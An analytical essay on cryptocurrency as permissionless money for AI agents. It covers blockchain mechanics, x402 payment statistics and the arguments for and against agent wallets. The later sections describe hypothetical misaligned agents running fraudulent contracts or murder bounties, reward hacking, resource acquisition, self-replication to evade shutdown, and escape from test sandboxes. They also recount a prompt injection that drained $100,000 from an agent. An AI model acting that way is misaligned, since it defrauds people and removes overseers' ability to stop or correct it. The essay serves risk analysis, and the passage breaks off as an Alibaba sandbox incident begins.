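# Cryptocurrency as Permissionless Money for Autonomous AI Agents

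## How blockchains record ownership and run programs

Cryptocurrency is digital money whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep identical copies of and update by common rules. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, has run since 2009. Ethereum, which followed in 2015, added the ability to store and run programs on the ledger. An AI agent is software that takes an instruction in ordinary language, uses a language model to work out the steps, and carries them out through other software. An agent can control cryptocurrency because control of a balance depends on having a secret number, which a program can store as well as a person can.

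Some people conclude that cryptocurrency is the natural money for AI agents. Others worry that a misaligned agent (one whose aims differ from those of its makers or users) might hold funds that no bank can take away. Still others think cryptocurrency matters less than either group supposes. Much of the disagreement depends on what the technology lets a program do without anyone's consent, most of which can be illustrated with a single payment.

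### One payment, step by step

Suppose a program has to pay a supplier 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's own coin. It first generates a private key, the secret number that authorizes spending from a blockchain address. The key is a random number 64 hexadecimal characters long, with roughly 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody will find it by guessing. The program computes a public key from the private key, then computes a hash (a fixed-length digest) of the public key and takes the last 20 bytes as its address, which works like an account number. These calculations are easy to run but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so the program can publish its address safely. Creating such an account costs nothing, according to the ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts*, and a machine with no internet connection can do it.

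The new address is empty. Someone has to send it ether before it can pay anybody.

Next the program writes a transaction. Another ethereum.org guide, *Transactions*, lists all the fields, which include the sender's and recipient's addresses, the amount, a counter that prevents anyone from replaying an old payment, limits on the fee, and an optional space for data. There is no field for a name. The program then signs the transaction with its private key, and anyone can check the signature without seeing the key. If someone changes the amount in transit, the signature is no longer valid. *Transactions* describes the sending account as "managed by a human", but the network does not check whether it is.

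The program sends the signed transaction to a node, one of the computers that run Ethereum. The node checks that the sender has enough ether and that the signature came from the right key, as the guide *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* explains. If both checks pass, the node adds the transaction to its list of pending transactions and passes it to other nodes, which do the same.

Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator, more or less at random, to propose the next block of transactions. Validators deposit at least 32 ETH as security and can lose it for cheating, for instance by proposing two different blocks at once. The other validators rerun the transactions and vote for the block if the results agree. Some users send their transactions straight to builders, specialist firms that assemble blocks. The Glamsterdam upgrade will make the division of work between builders and proposers part of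 the protocol, but core developers had set no date for it on the main network by late November 2026, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

Nobody in this sequence checks the payer's identity, but a US bank must identify its customers. Under the *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must generally obtain a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, plus a date of birth for an individual. It must then verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity, and check the name against government lists of suspected terrorists. A company can satisfy the rule with papers such as articles of incorporation. A program has neither a birth date nor a taxpayer number, so it can use a bank account only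 through a person or company that has the papers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI.

### Fees and finality

The payment costs a fee, which Ethereum users call gas. The fee is the computation a transaction needs, in units of gas, multiplied by a price per unit. That price has two parts: a base fee, which the protocol sets and then destroys, and a tip that goes to the validator. The guide *Gas and fees* works through a transfer of 1 ETH, which takes 21,000 units. With a base fee of 10 gwei (billionths of an ether) and a tip of 2 gwei,

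21,000 × (10 + 2) = 252,000 gwei = 0.000252 ETH.

At $3,000 per ether, that comes to about 76 cents. The cost can change quickly. Each full block raises the base fee by 12.5%. A run of 48 full blocks, which takes under ten minutes, would multiply the base fee by about 285. The network needs fees to protect it from spam because nobody can ban a spammer who can create new addresses for free.

A payment in a block can still be undone until it reaches finality, the point after which the network will not reverse it. On Ethereum this takes two rounds of voting by validators who hold at least two-thirds of the deposited ether. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the effort to speed up finality, puts the minimum at 768 seconds and the average at 960, or 16 minutes. Finalizing a conflicting history would cost attackers at least a third of all the deposited ether, or almost 13 million ETH when he wrote.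 Many businesses don't wait for finality. Exchanges usually credit a deposit after a set number of further blocks, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a fast transfer between blockchains that waits about 20 seconds. Bitcoin has no formal point of finality. As the ethereum.org *Frequently Asked Questions* on proof of stake explain, a Bitcoin payment only becomes harder to reverse as more blocks are added after it, and the recipient decides when that is safe enough.

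### Pseudonymous, not anonymous

Bitcoin and Ethereum publish the amount, time and both addresses of every payment, but not the owners' names. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) therefore classes most blockchains as pseudonymous and allows that only some may achieve full anonymity. Once anyone links an address to a person, all of that address's payments, including past ones, can be linked to that person. Often, an exchange that knows its customer's identity reveals the link in response to a government request. Investigators can also infer from payment patterns that several addresses have the same owner.

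Marino and Juels add that pseudonymity may hide whether the owner of an address is a person or an AI agent, as well as the owner's name. A valid signature looks the same from either kind of owner.

### Smart contracts and stablecoins

Ethereum has a second kind of account, called a smart contract, which has no private key. It is a program stored on the blockchain that holds funds and moves them by its own rules. It runs only when a transaction calls it, and whoever deploys it cannot change its code afterwards. However, they can write the code from the start to give a particular key special powers over the contract, which is especially important for the tokens people most often use as money.

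Ether and bitcoin are native coins. The ledger itself records their balances, and no company backs them or owes their holders anything. Most other tokens are entries in a table inside a smart contract. To send one, the program addresses its transaction to the contract rather than to the payee. The transaction's data field contains the encoded name of a function, such as "transfer", followed by the payee's address and the amount. The contract's code determines whether the transfer goes through.

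A stablecoin is a token of this sort that is meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The two best known are USDC and Tether's USDT. Usually a company issues the tokens, holds reserves to back them and promises to redeem them for dollars. Holders avoid the price swings of bitcoin and ether, but they depend on the company to keep sound reserves, and the token's contract lets the company stop an address from moving the tokens (an issuer freeze). Ethereum accepts fees only in ether, so an agent that holds USDC also needs some ether, or a third party willing to pay the fee for it.

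Decentralized finance (DeFi) means trading, lending and similar services run by smart contracts. Its simplest building block is the automated market maker, a contract that trades two tokens from a shared pool at a price set by a formula. The classic formula is

x · y = k,

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool and k stays constant through each trade, if one ignores the pool's own fee. Take a pool of 1,000 ETH and 3,000,000 USDC, so that k is 3 billion and the quoted price is 3,000 USDC per ether. An agent sells 10 ETH to it. The pool now holds 1,010 ETH, and to keep k the same it must hold 3,000,000,000 / 1,010 ≈ 2,970,297 USDC. It pays out the difference, 29,703 USDC, and not the 30,000 that the quoted price suggested.

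Slippage is the gap between the quoted price and the average price a trade gets, here about 1%. It grows with the size of the trade relative to the pool. A sale of Δx loses a fraction Δx / (x + Δx) of its value at the quoted price, so selling 100 ETH to the same pool would lose about 9%, and selling 1,000 ETH would lose half. No person approves or negotiates these trades, but the pool can only pay out what other people have put into it.

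### Layer-2 networks

Developers have built networks on top of Ethereum to make payments cheaper and faster. These layer-2 networks run transactions on their own machines and post a record of them to Ethereum, which is called layer 1 in this context. Users sign transactions the same way as on Ethereum. On Base, a layer-2 network launched by the US exchange Coinbase, the fee combines a charge for running the transaction and a charge for recording it on Ethereum.

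The sequencer receives users' transactions, decides their order and builds the blocks. On Linea, each transaction passes through the sequencer before Ethereum finalizes it, according to the operator's own *Transaction lifecycle*. One organization usually runs the sequencer. *Understanding Sequencer Decentralization*, by researchers at the engineering firm Nethermind, warns that a central sequencer can shut out a user's transactions for long periods, reorder them for profit, or go offline and freeze the network. The sequencer cannot simply take users' funds, because layer 1 enforces who owns what. In April 2026, the stablecoin firm Eco, which sells products in this market, counted six large networks that each had a single sequencer operator, including Arbitrum, Base and OP Mainnet.

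A user whom the sequencer ignores can often force a transaction through Ethereum, but this is slow and more expensive. A contributor to the Ethereum research forum thread *Based preconfirmations* gave the delay on Arbitrum as 24 hours. *Unstoppable Sequencing*, a proposal on the same forum, starts from the premise that sending transactions through layer 1 one at a time is too expensive to sustain a whole network. An agent could withdraw its money this way, but it could hardly conduct its daily business.

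### How an AI agent signs

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a request in an agreed format, for example the name of a payment tool with an amount and an address. The software around the model reads the request and runs the tool, which builds the transaction, signs it with the private key and broadcasts it. The result comes back to the model as text. Coinbase's AgentKit is one ready-made set of such tools. Marino and Juels note that an agent could in principle write its own using public programming libraries.

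A crypto agent is an AI agent that can sign blockchain transactions, with or without human approval of each one. The model doesn't need to see the key, because the tool or a wallet company can keep it. The developer may also set a spending cap or require a person's approval before a transaction is signed. "The agent has a wallet" can therefore describe very different arrangements. If the developer keeps a copy of the key, for example, the developer can also move the money. Whether software can hold funds that no person controls is a separate engineering question.

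The network processes a signed transaction whether or not anyone intended it. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, with no bank to contact about the mistake.

### Three senses of "permissionless"

A system is permissionless if it lets anyone use it without account approval or proof of identity. A payment usually passes through more than one system, so even if one is permissionless, another may not be.

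A blockchain is permissionless in the strongest sense at the ledger, where anyone who can generate a key can hold native coins and submit a valid transaction. Even there, somebody still chooses which transactions go into a block. The *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledge that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is currently hard to prove. A later upgrade is supposed to make it harder for block builders to leave out valid transactions, but The Block reported in November 2026 that developers were debating whether to drop that feature and work on defences against quantum computers instead. On a layer-2 network, one company usually chooses which transactions to include.

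A token's contract code sets the terms for using it. Anyone with an address can receive and send USDC without applying to Circle, its issuer, but Circle can stop them by freezing that address.

Most of the services around the ledger and its tokens are not permissionless. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money (off-ramps) and companies that keep customers' keys for them generally have to make the know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks required of financial firms. Allen and colleagues recount that as early as 2013, guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, treated "exchangers" and "administrators" of virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. A self-hosted wallet, whose keys its user holds, is permissionless.

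| What an agent has | Identity check needed to hold it? | Who can block a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ether in a self-hosted wallet on Ethereum | No | Nobody alone; block builders and validators can delay it |
| USDC in a self-hosted wallet on Ethereum | No | Circle |
| USDC in a self-hosted wallet on a layer-2 network | No | Circle; the sequencer's operator can delay it |
| Either coin in an account at an exchange | Yes, on the person or company that opens it | The exchange |

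Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "generally cannot be frozen", but they also describe how stablecoin companies build freezing powers into their contracts. Both are right, because a company can freeze its own token even though accounts on the underlying ledger generally can't be frozen. An agent paid in dollars will mostly hold such tokens.

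## The case that cryptocurrency is the natural money for AI agents

The proposal that machines should hold cryptocurrency is about ten years older than the AI agents that now do so. Mike Hearn, a Bitcoin developer, presented it at the Turing Festival in Edinburgh on 23 August 2013. In *The Future of Money*, Duivestein (2014) summarizes Hearn's idea that a machine with its own bitcoin wallet could make business decisions and become an economic agent.

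Hearn's example was a driverless car that owns itself. In the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* he says a passenger's phone would choose among such cars by price, comfort and record of completing rides. The car would let its passengers pay the road for a faster lane, at a price that depended on how many others wanted it. He said he was not assuming "any kind of Skynet-style artificial intelligence".

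Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, was writing about a software version of the idea at about the same time. *Mike Hearn discusses autonomous agents at Turing Festival 2013* (2014) pairs Hearn's talk with Buterin's three-part series on decentralized autonomous organizations, which run on software and hold their funds on a blockchain. At the time, people also called these organizations "autonomous agents." They could follow rules about money, but they could not read a supplier's offer and decide whether to take it until language models made that possible.

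In 2024 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, announced the company's first cryptocurrency payment from one AI to another. The buyer paid for text from another language model. "AI agents cannot get bank accounts, but they can get crypto wallets," he wrote. He argued that without money an agent could not rent computing power, book a flight, get past a paywall or buy an advertisement, so nobody could leave it alone for a few days and expect useful work. He also invited developers to connect their models to Coinbase's wallets. The economist Alex Tabarrok quoted the statement in Marginal Revolution's *Crypto is the Money for AIs* and agreed, adding that AI might be the "saving grace" of a technology that had progressed slowly.

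Circle, whose chief executive is Jeremy Allaire, made a narrower claim in 2026. BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that the company told the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis it expects card networks to handle purchases that consumers ask agents to make, and stablecoins to handle payments between machines.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the advocates' case has four premises:

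1. An agent cannot pass the identity checks that banks make, so it cannot open an account of its own.
2. Agents make many payments that are too small for card networks to process economically.
3. Agents work across borders and at all hours.
4. Agents deal with strangers, so they need code to enforce the terms of a deal.

If these are all true, agents need money that software can hold directly, send at any time for almost nothing, and control with programmed rules. A stablecoin on a blockchain with low fees seems to meet these needs.

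The premise about identity is true of agents, but it is also true of every other program. It matters only when nobody lets the agent use an account. Armstrong's agent books a flight for a user, who probably has a card. Even agents that pay in cryptocurrency usually have someone funding them. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes developers who put stablecoins into an agent's wallet as an allowance and let it spend them without approving each purchase.

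The premise is stronger when it concerns accounts with sellers rather than banks. Many online services sell access through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026) lists five steps in the usual way of paying for one: open an account, pass an identity check, buy credits or a subscription, manage a secret access code, and pay. A developer whose script always calls the same service does this once, but an agent that chooses services as it works would need someone to do it for every new seller, perhaps for a two-cent purchase. This is probably the best reason to think that payments by agents need something that other automated payments do not.

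The premise about small payments applies to any automated payment, whether or not AI is involved. Card payments commonly carry a fixed fee of 30 cents, which is six times the price of a five-cent purchase. LeoDex's *AI agents settle $73M on crypto rails, Keyrock report shows* cites an estimate that 76% of agents' payments are below 30 cents. A weather station that buys data every minute has the same problem with fees. The estimate also comes from payment systems designed for tiny amounts. It shows that people use those systems for tiny amounts, but not that agents couldn't combine their purchases into one monthly bill.

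Scheduled scripts run at night too, so agents aren't alone in needing round-the-clock, cross-border payment. Will Su, head of digital assets research at the asset manager BlackRock, told Chainalysis that agents could create considerable demand for small payments at all hours, as BTC-ECHO reports. Cryptocurrency would be too slow to save the one-millisecond trading opportunity that Webeconomia imagines an agent losing while it waits for a person to approve a payment. A typical cryptocurrency purchase by an agent takes about a second, according to *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) by the blockchain data company Bitquery.

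Dealing with strangers is a bigger problem for an agent that picks its own suppliers than for a script with one supplier. A smart contract can help by holding a payment in escrow until the buyer has received the goods. But x402, the payment protocol that most crypto agents use, normally sends the full amount straight to the seller. On the Base blockchain, Bitquery found escrow in a separate Coinbase checkout contract, where buyers obtained 70 refunds on about 168,000 payments in August 2026. Agents also still lack seller reputations that they can check for themselves, according to Hodge (2026) in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs.

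Allen and colleagues see promise in cryptocurrency's low fees and in accounts that need no human owner. They also note that the industry has mostly shown that agents can pay in cryptocurrency, and they ask the industry to measure the advantage over centralized alternatives.

### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. It is named after 402, "Payment Required", a status code in HTTP, the protocol browsers and web servers use to communicate. The code has been reserved since 1997, but hardly anyone used it. Suppose an agent needs a search result that costs one cent.

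1. The agent's software sends an ordinary web request to the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the accepted means of payment.
3. If the price is within the agent's budget, the wallet signs an authorization to move one cent of USDC to the seller.
4. The software repeats the request with the signed authorization attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the sale, checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the gas.
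6. The USDC contract moves the cent, and the server returns the search result.

The agent doesn't need an account with the seller or an access code, because the payment unlocks the service. It also doesn't need ether, because the facilitator pays the gas fees. Version 2 of the protocol, which Coinbase released in December 2025, handles several blockchains in a single format and can connect to conventional payment systems, according to the crypto firm Galaxy. It also lets a returning buyer reuse a session instead of making a new blockchain payment for each request.

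Agents' payments on Base, which Armstrong called "free" in 2024, can be free for the buyer, but somebody has to pay the network. Bitquery calculated that gas cost about a fifth of the value of a typical payment on Base in August 2026, or roughly 0.12 cents on the median payment of 0.6 cents. Facilitators, the companies that process the payments, covered this themselves, and Bitquery found only one that charged merchants a fee. The others might start charging too, but even a few tenths of a cent would be far below the fixed fee on a card payment.

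### How much agents have bought

Advocates most often cite a figure from *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, a report that Chainalysis published on 14 October 2026. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*, gives the total on Base as about 138.5 million payments by the end of September, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025 according to Grigera Naón. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The Turkish news report *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* adds that the most common amount was between 1 and 10 cents, and that buyers paid for data, financial analysis, code checks and answers from AI models. It also cautions that 138 million is the number of payments, not of users or dollars.

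Press accounts of the report give no dollar total, but if 87% of the 138.5 million payments were for 10 cents or less, those payments totaled at most about $12 million.

Other firms have estimated the value, using different networks and periods. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* estimates about $15 million after adjustments. Hodge found $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon. Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents' Payment Layer* reports a higher estimate from the trading firm Keyrock.

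| Estimate | Payments | Value | Average payment | Share in USDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, from May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents | – |
| TRM Labs, from May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents | 99.6% |
| Keyrock, from May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents | 98.6% |

The averages are much higher than the typical payment because a few large transfers pull them up. Bitquery reports a larger figure, $2.6 billion for August 2026, but it covers every payment that uses the same kind of signed authorization as x402, and 88% of the money went through a single contract for a bridge, a service that moves value from one blockchain to another. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) also gives a larger figure, 75 million payments worth $24 million for 30 days in July. That is hard to reconcile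 with Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often*, which reports 8.7 million payments for a week in mid-August, the busiest of the year to that point.

A running total doesn't show how uneven the growth was, because it can only rise. BeInCrypto, using data from the analytics firm Artemis, reported that payments fell from about 731,000 a day in December 2025 to about 57,000 in February 2026. Much of the earlier activity was speculation. Hodge found that the volume of late 2025 was largely consistent with people creating meme tokens, coins that trade on a joke or a trend. Payments recovered over the summer, but Bitquery found that one wallet on Base had been buying from the same address about three times a second since mid-July, or some 1.8 million payments a week.

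### How many of the payments come from agents

x402 doesn't require the buyer to be an AI agent. A scheduled script or a load test can send the same requests and leave the same record on the blockchain. Hodge therefore worked in two stages, first removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This removed about half the value, leaving $25.6 million.

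He then applied two tests to what remained. The permissive test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in price. The strict test also required them to do this for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining value passed, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. Hodge acknowledges that this estimate may be too low, because an agent that buys one service repeatedly at a fixed price would look like a script. It could also be too high, because a script can pay varying prices to several sellers.

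Bitquery used a looser definition, counting tiny payments that nobody approves as agent payments whether or not AI was behind them. Two repeating patterns made up 83% of them. One was the constantly active wallet on Base. The other was 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent on Polygon, which circulated between a few hundred payers and a few dozen recipients. The remaining 2.2 million payments a month were spread over thousands of buyers and sellers.

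Neither analysis rules out a small but real market. Grigera Naón reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so developers now seem to fund wallets with a task in mind. The share of wallets that received more money within 30 days rose from 70.6% to 89.3% in a year, although Chainalysis counted only wallets that had made payments on at least two different days, which excludes people who tried it once and stopped. Bitquery found that fewer than 6% of the addresses on Base that took a payment in July took another in August, when the median seller earned $2.50. But nearly all of the 95 addresses that had taken at least 1,000 payments came back.

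### Wallet products and the interests of their makers

Companies have built much more payment capacity than agents use. Coinbase's Agentic Wallets, released in 2026, give an agent a self-hosted wallet with spending controls and x402 payments, according to Value the Markets' *Coinbase Launches Agentic.Market to Enhance Machine-to-Machine Payments*. Coinbase also runs Agentic.Market, where agents can search for services to buy. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) describes another product, which lets people connect their existing Base wallets to an agent. The foundation that now oversees x402 started in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. This is good evidence that large companies expect agents to spend money, but weaker evidence that agents already do. Hodge estimates that the agents he could identify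 moved between $5,000 and $11,000 a month in 2026.

Most prominent advocates of this argument would profit if it were right. Coinbase sells wallets to developers and runs Base, where most x402 payments take place. Circle issues the token agents pay with. The firms that measure the market also have commercial interests. Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell blockchain analysis, Bitquery sells the data, and Visa runs a competing card network and has a part in a rival protocol for machine payments. These interests don't justify dismissing the firms' figures, especially since Bitquery and TRM Labs publish results that make the market look smaller, even though they would like to serve it. But Armstrong's claim that agents cannot get bank accounts deserves the same scrutiny as any other sales pitch.

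BTC-ECHO notes that agents pay mainly in stablecoins rather than bitcoin or ether, and leaves open whether they will ever create demand for either coin. Hearn's cars were meant to hold bitcoin, which no company issues, whereas today's agents hold digital dollars issued by a company. The advocates' evidence therefore supports using blockchains to move small sums between programs much more strongly than it supports cryptocurrency as a separate money for machines.

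## The case that it is dangerous in the hands of a misaligned AI

AI agents can hold cryptocurrency without a bank's consent. This is part of the case for giving it to them, but it also means that a misbehaving agent can hold money. Marino and Juels make this argument against it in a position paper published in 2025 and revised in 2026. They claim that wallets and smart contracts create "categorically new vectors of AI harm", meaning kinds of harm that would not arise if the same agents used ordinary money.

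Their running example is a pyramid scheme. A person tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent, perhaps because it is misaligned, writes a smart contract that defrauds investors and puts it on a blockchain. Nobody can delete the contract, so the agent keeps collecting the proceeds. No bank can refund the victims, and the police may never find out who or what launched the scheme.

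### From four properties to three kinds of harm

Marino and Juels derive the danger from four properties of blockchains:

- Sovereignty: no bank, government or other single party can freeze an account or halt a transaction.
- Immutability: nobody can reverse a recorded transaction or alter a deployed contract.
- Pseudonymity: balances belong to addresses, not to named people.
- Trustless transactions: a contract pays automatically once someone meets its conditions, so strangers can deal with each other without trust.

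They trace three kinds of harm to these properties. "Autonomy", which follows from sovereignty and immutability, is harm that people cannot easily stop or undo. "Anonymity" is harm that people cannot trace to a particular agent, or cannot recognize as an agent's work at all. "Automaticity" is harm that an agent commits with help from others, who take part because a contract guarantees their payment.

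The argument for autonomy is stronger for a fraudulent contract than for the agent that wrote it. The contract stays on Ethereum even if the agent no longer runs, although it still needs new victims, who usually have to hear about it somewhere other than the blockchain. Sovereignty protects the agent's ether but not the computer on which the agent runs, and if someone switches off that computer, the agent can't spend the ether. Marino and Juels answer this with agents that run on decentralized networks of protected hardware, though how independent that makes them is a separate question. Most of the money agents use also lacks sovereignty, because it is USDC, which Circle can freeze. Marino and Juels reply that users can avoid such controls by choosing services with lax identity checks.

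Irreversible payments are a more immediate problem for the people who own agents. An attacker got AIxbt, a popular agent, to send them $100,000 worth of ether by injecting commands into it. Neither this attack nor Lobstar Wilde's mistaken tip required a misaligned agent.

Marino and Juels imagine a rogue AI that uses anonymity to raise money unnoticed, through routine trades that look like everyone else's. But an agent also has to run on somebody's hardware, so following its money is only one way to find it. They make a stronger point about measurement, which is that nobody can say how much harm agents do if their payments can't be told apart from people's. Hodge had this difficulty even with a legitimate market, where his two tests for agents gave results that differed more than tenfold.

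Automaticity is the most speculative of the three. In a darker version of the scenario, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract that offers a bounty for killing them. But a contract can't detect a death without an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to the blockchain, so the killer would have to trust the oracle even if he didn't have to trust the agent. The guarantee of payment is more useful for digital goods that a contract can check itself. For ordinary purchases such as computing power, the agent could just pay in advance, and the seller might not know that the customer was an AI.

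In their section on alternate views, Marino and Juels concede that off-ramps and stablecoin controls weaken sovereignty, that public records can undo pseudonymity, that Ethereum has rolled back transactions at least once, and that some contracts contain "escape hatches". They write that these limits would make the harms milder. Several of their proposed defences, such as reversible transactions and kill switches for contracts, would deliberately add more such limits.

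The paper also responds to the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. It argues that agents add scale and tend to err, be misaligned, and pursue intermediate goals of their own. That is a good reason to expect more of these crimes, but calling them "categorically new" still seems too strong. One of the paper's references is a news story about a New Zealander convicted over a $1.7 million cryptocurrency pyramid scheme, and an agent's version would differ mainly in that there might be nobody to convict.

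### Why a misaligned system might seek money

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Money is an obvious candidate, because it buys computing power, services and people's help, which are useful for making paperclips, curing a disease or almost anything else. AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same instrumental ones. Allen and colleagues give acquiring resources and self-preservation as examples. On this view, a system could be dangerous without valuing money for its own sake or wishing anyone harm.

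Reward hacking can also lead an AI to misuse money. A system that learns to satisfy the letter of its objective may find a shortcut its developers overlooked, and money makes many shortcuts possible. For instance, an agent given a sales target for a shop could meet it by buying the stock itself.

This reasoning shows that money would be useful to a misaligned system, but not that a particular system plans far enough ahead to seek it, or that the benefit would outweigh the risk of getting caught. An agent with a ten-minute task and an adequate budget has little to gain from a secret account, while one that runs for months on an open-ended goal has more to gain. The reasoning also applies to resources in general, so cryptocurrency matters only if it is easier for the system to get, keep or spend than the alternatives. For example, a misaligned system inside an AI company might do better to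 misuse the company's computers than to rent its own.

Safety researchers have nevertheless tested for this possibility. Beth Barnes led the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that examined GPT-4 before its release. The interview *Crash Testing GPT-4* describes her focus as models that might try to seize power on their own, rather than models that help a person do harm. A model attempting this would need money early, since it would have to find its own computing power once it had escaped its developers.

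### Wallet tasks and dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is one that would let a model cause great harm if it tried to. Barnes writes in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did* (2023) that ARC's work on GPT-4 and Claude focused on whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight on its own. She did not think the systems of the time were capable enough to pose very large risks, but thought this could change quickly.

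Her team's early pilot had twelve tasks, ranging from listing the BBC's most-read articles to setting up a Bitcoin wallet that could send and receive payments. The wallet task was a useful test because it was a small, checkable part of acquiring resources and required several skills at once. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), the host, Daniel Filan, uses setting up a new Bitcoin address on a new computer as his example of an end-to-end test, and contrasts it with academic research on whether a model can reason in some specific way.

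Success at the task is weak evidence that an agent can obtain money, because a new wallet is empty. The test measures whether an agent can install and operate unfamiliar software, and it has become less informative now that companies give agents ready-made wallets.

Marino and Juels go further and argue that the ability to access cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability. They reason that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that acquiring it is practically the same as acquiring resources. That may be true, but an agent that can access cryptocurrency can't necessarily acquire any, since it may have a working wallet but no way to fund it.

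They also list eight further capabilities that cryptocurrency could give an agent, including self-replication, political influence, cyberattacks and the acquisition of weapons. The agent gets each of these by buying something, which it could also do with a large enough bank balance, so the list is an argument about agents with money. How much the list adds to the case against cryptocurrency depends on how many of the sellers accept cryptocurrency and how many would refuse an agent that tried to pay another way.

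Their practical recommendation is more convincing. They want developers to test every agent's ability to use blockchains before release, even if it has no wallet, because it might find or write the tools itself. Spending caps and human approval on the wallet a developer supplies don't restrict a second wallet that the agent creates with its own key.

### Agents that pay for their own operation

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what an agent would need in order to survive on its own earnings. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation without ongoing human participation. They expect such agents to develop in four stages:

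1. A person supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and money, and can end it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but whoever hosts it can still shut it down.
3. The agent uses its earnings to run copies of itself elsewhere, so that no single shutdown ends it.
4. The agent also revises its own strategies and code as conditions change.

An agent reaches the second stage when

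E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and the costs are those of running the model, using outside tools, renting computers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. The third stage requires copies to start faster than people can take them down. Cryptocurrency matters most at the second stage, where the agent needs to receive and spend money without a verified identity.

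There is little evidence that agents can break even. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite a model whose maker says it costs about a dollar an hour to run. A week of continuous work at that rate would cost $168 before tools and hosting, which suggests that such an agent would barely pay for itself. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects, one leading agent completed only 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. Agents have improved since then, but Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both an agent's earnings and its spending. They add that small errors accumulate over long tasks, and that agents which modify themselves often lose abilities.

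Qu and colleagues don't regard these obstacles as lasting. They argue that an agent could be profitable in one narrow line of work and that costs are falling. They reply to the objection that cloud companies and governments would intervene by saying that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That is probably correct, but how dangerous these agents would be depends heavily on their prevalence. They answer that botnets and early malware also looked marginal at first but had lasting effects.

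Developers keep some influence over the agents that Qu and colleagues analyse. Because developers usually want a share of the profits, Qu and colleagues expect early agents to share a wallet with their developers, and a developer who empties a fully shared wallet can stop the agent from paying its bills. The agents also keep the goals their developers gave them. An agent that faithfully maximizes revenue could still drift into fraud or spam if those paid better, so some of the danger comes from obedience to a badly chosen goal.

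Allen and colleagues describe a related threat, "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its test environment and copy itself. Under their definition, the agent may have a cryptocurrency wallet but doesn't need one. They report that existing models have made working copies of themselves on the same machine but have not completed the whole process on outside infrastructure. The tests behind the second finding predate the newest models, so it may not hold for long.

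Models could do many of the separate steps but struggled in particular with identity verification. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency avoids a bank's identity check, but a company that rents out computers may still check its customers' identities, however they pay. Qu and colleagues note that a growing number of services accept cryptocurrency, which may leave fewer such obstacles over time.

### The Alibaba mining incident

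The closest thing to a real case comes from researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built ROME, a model that carries out multi-step tasks by writing and running code. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and ran its code in sandboxes, closed environments meant to contain it.

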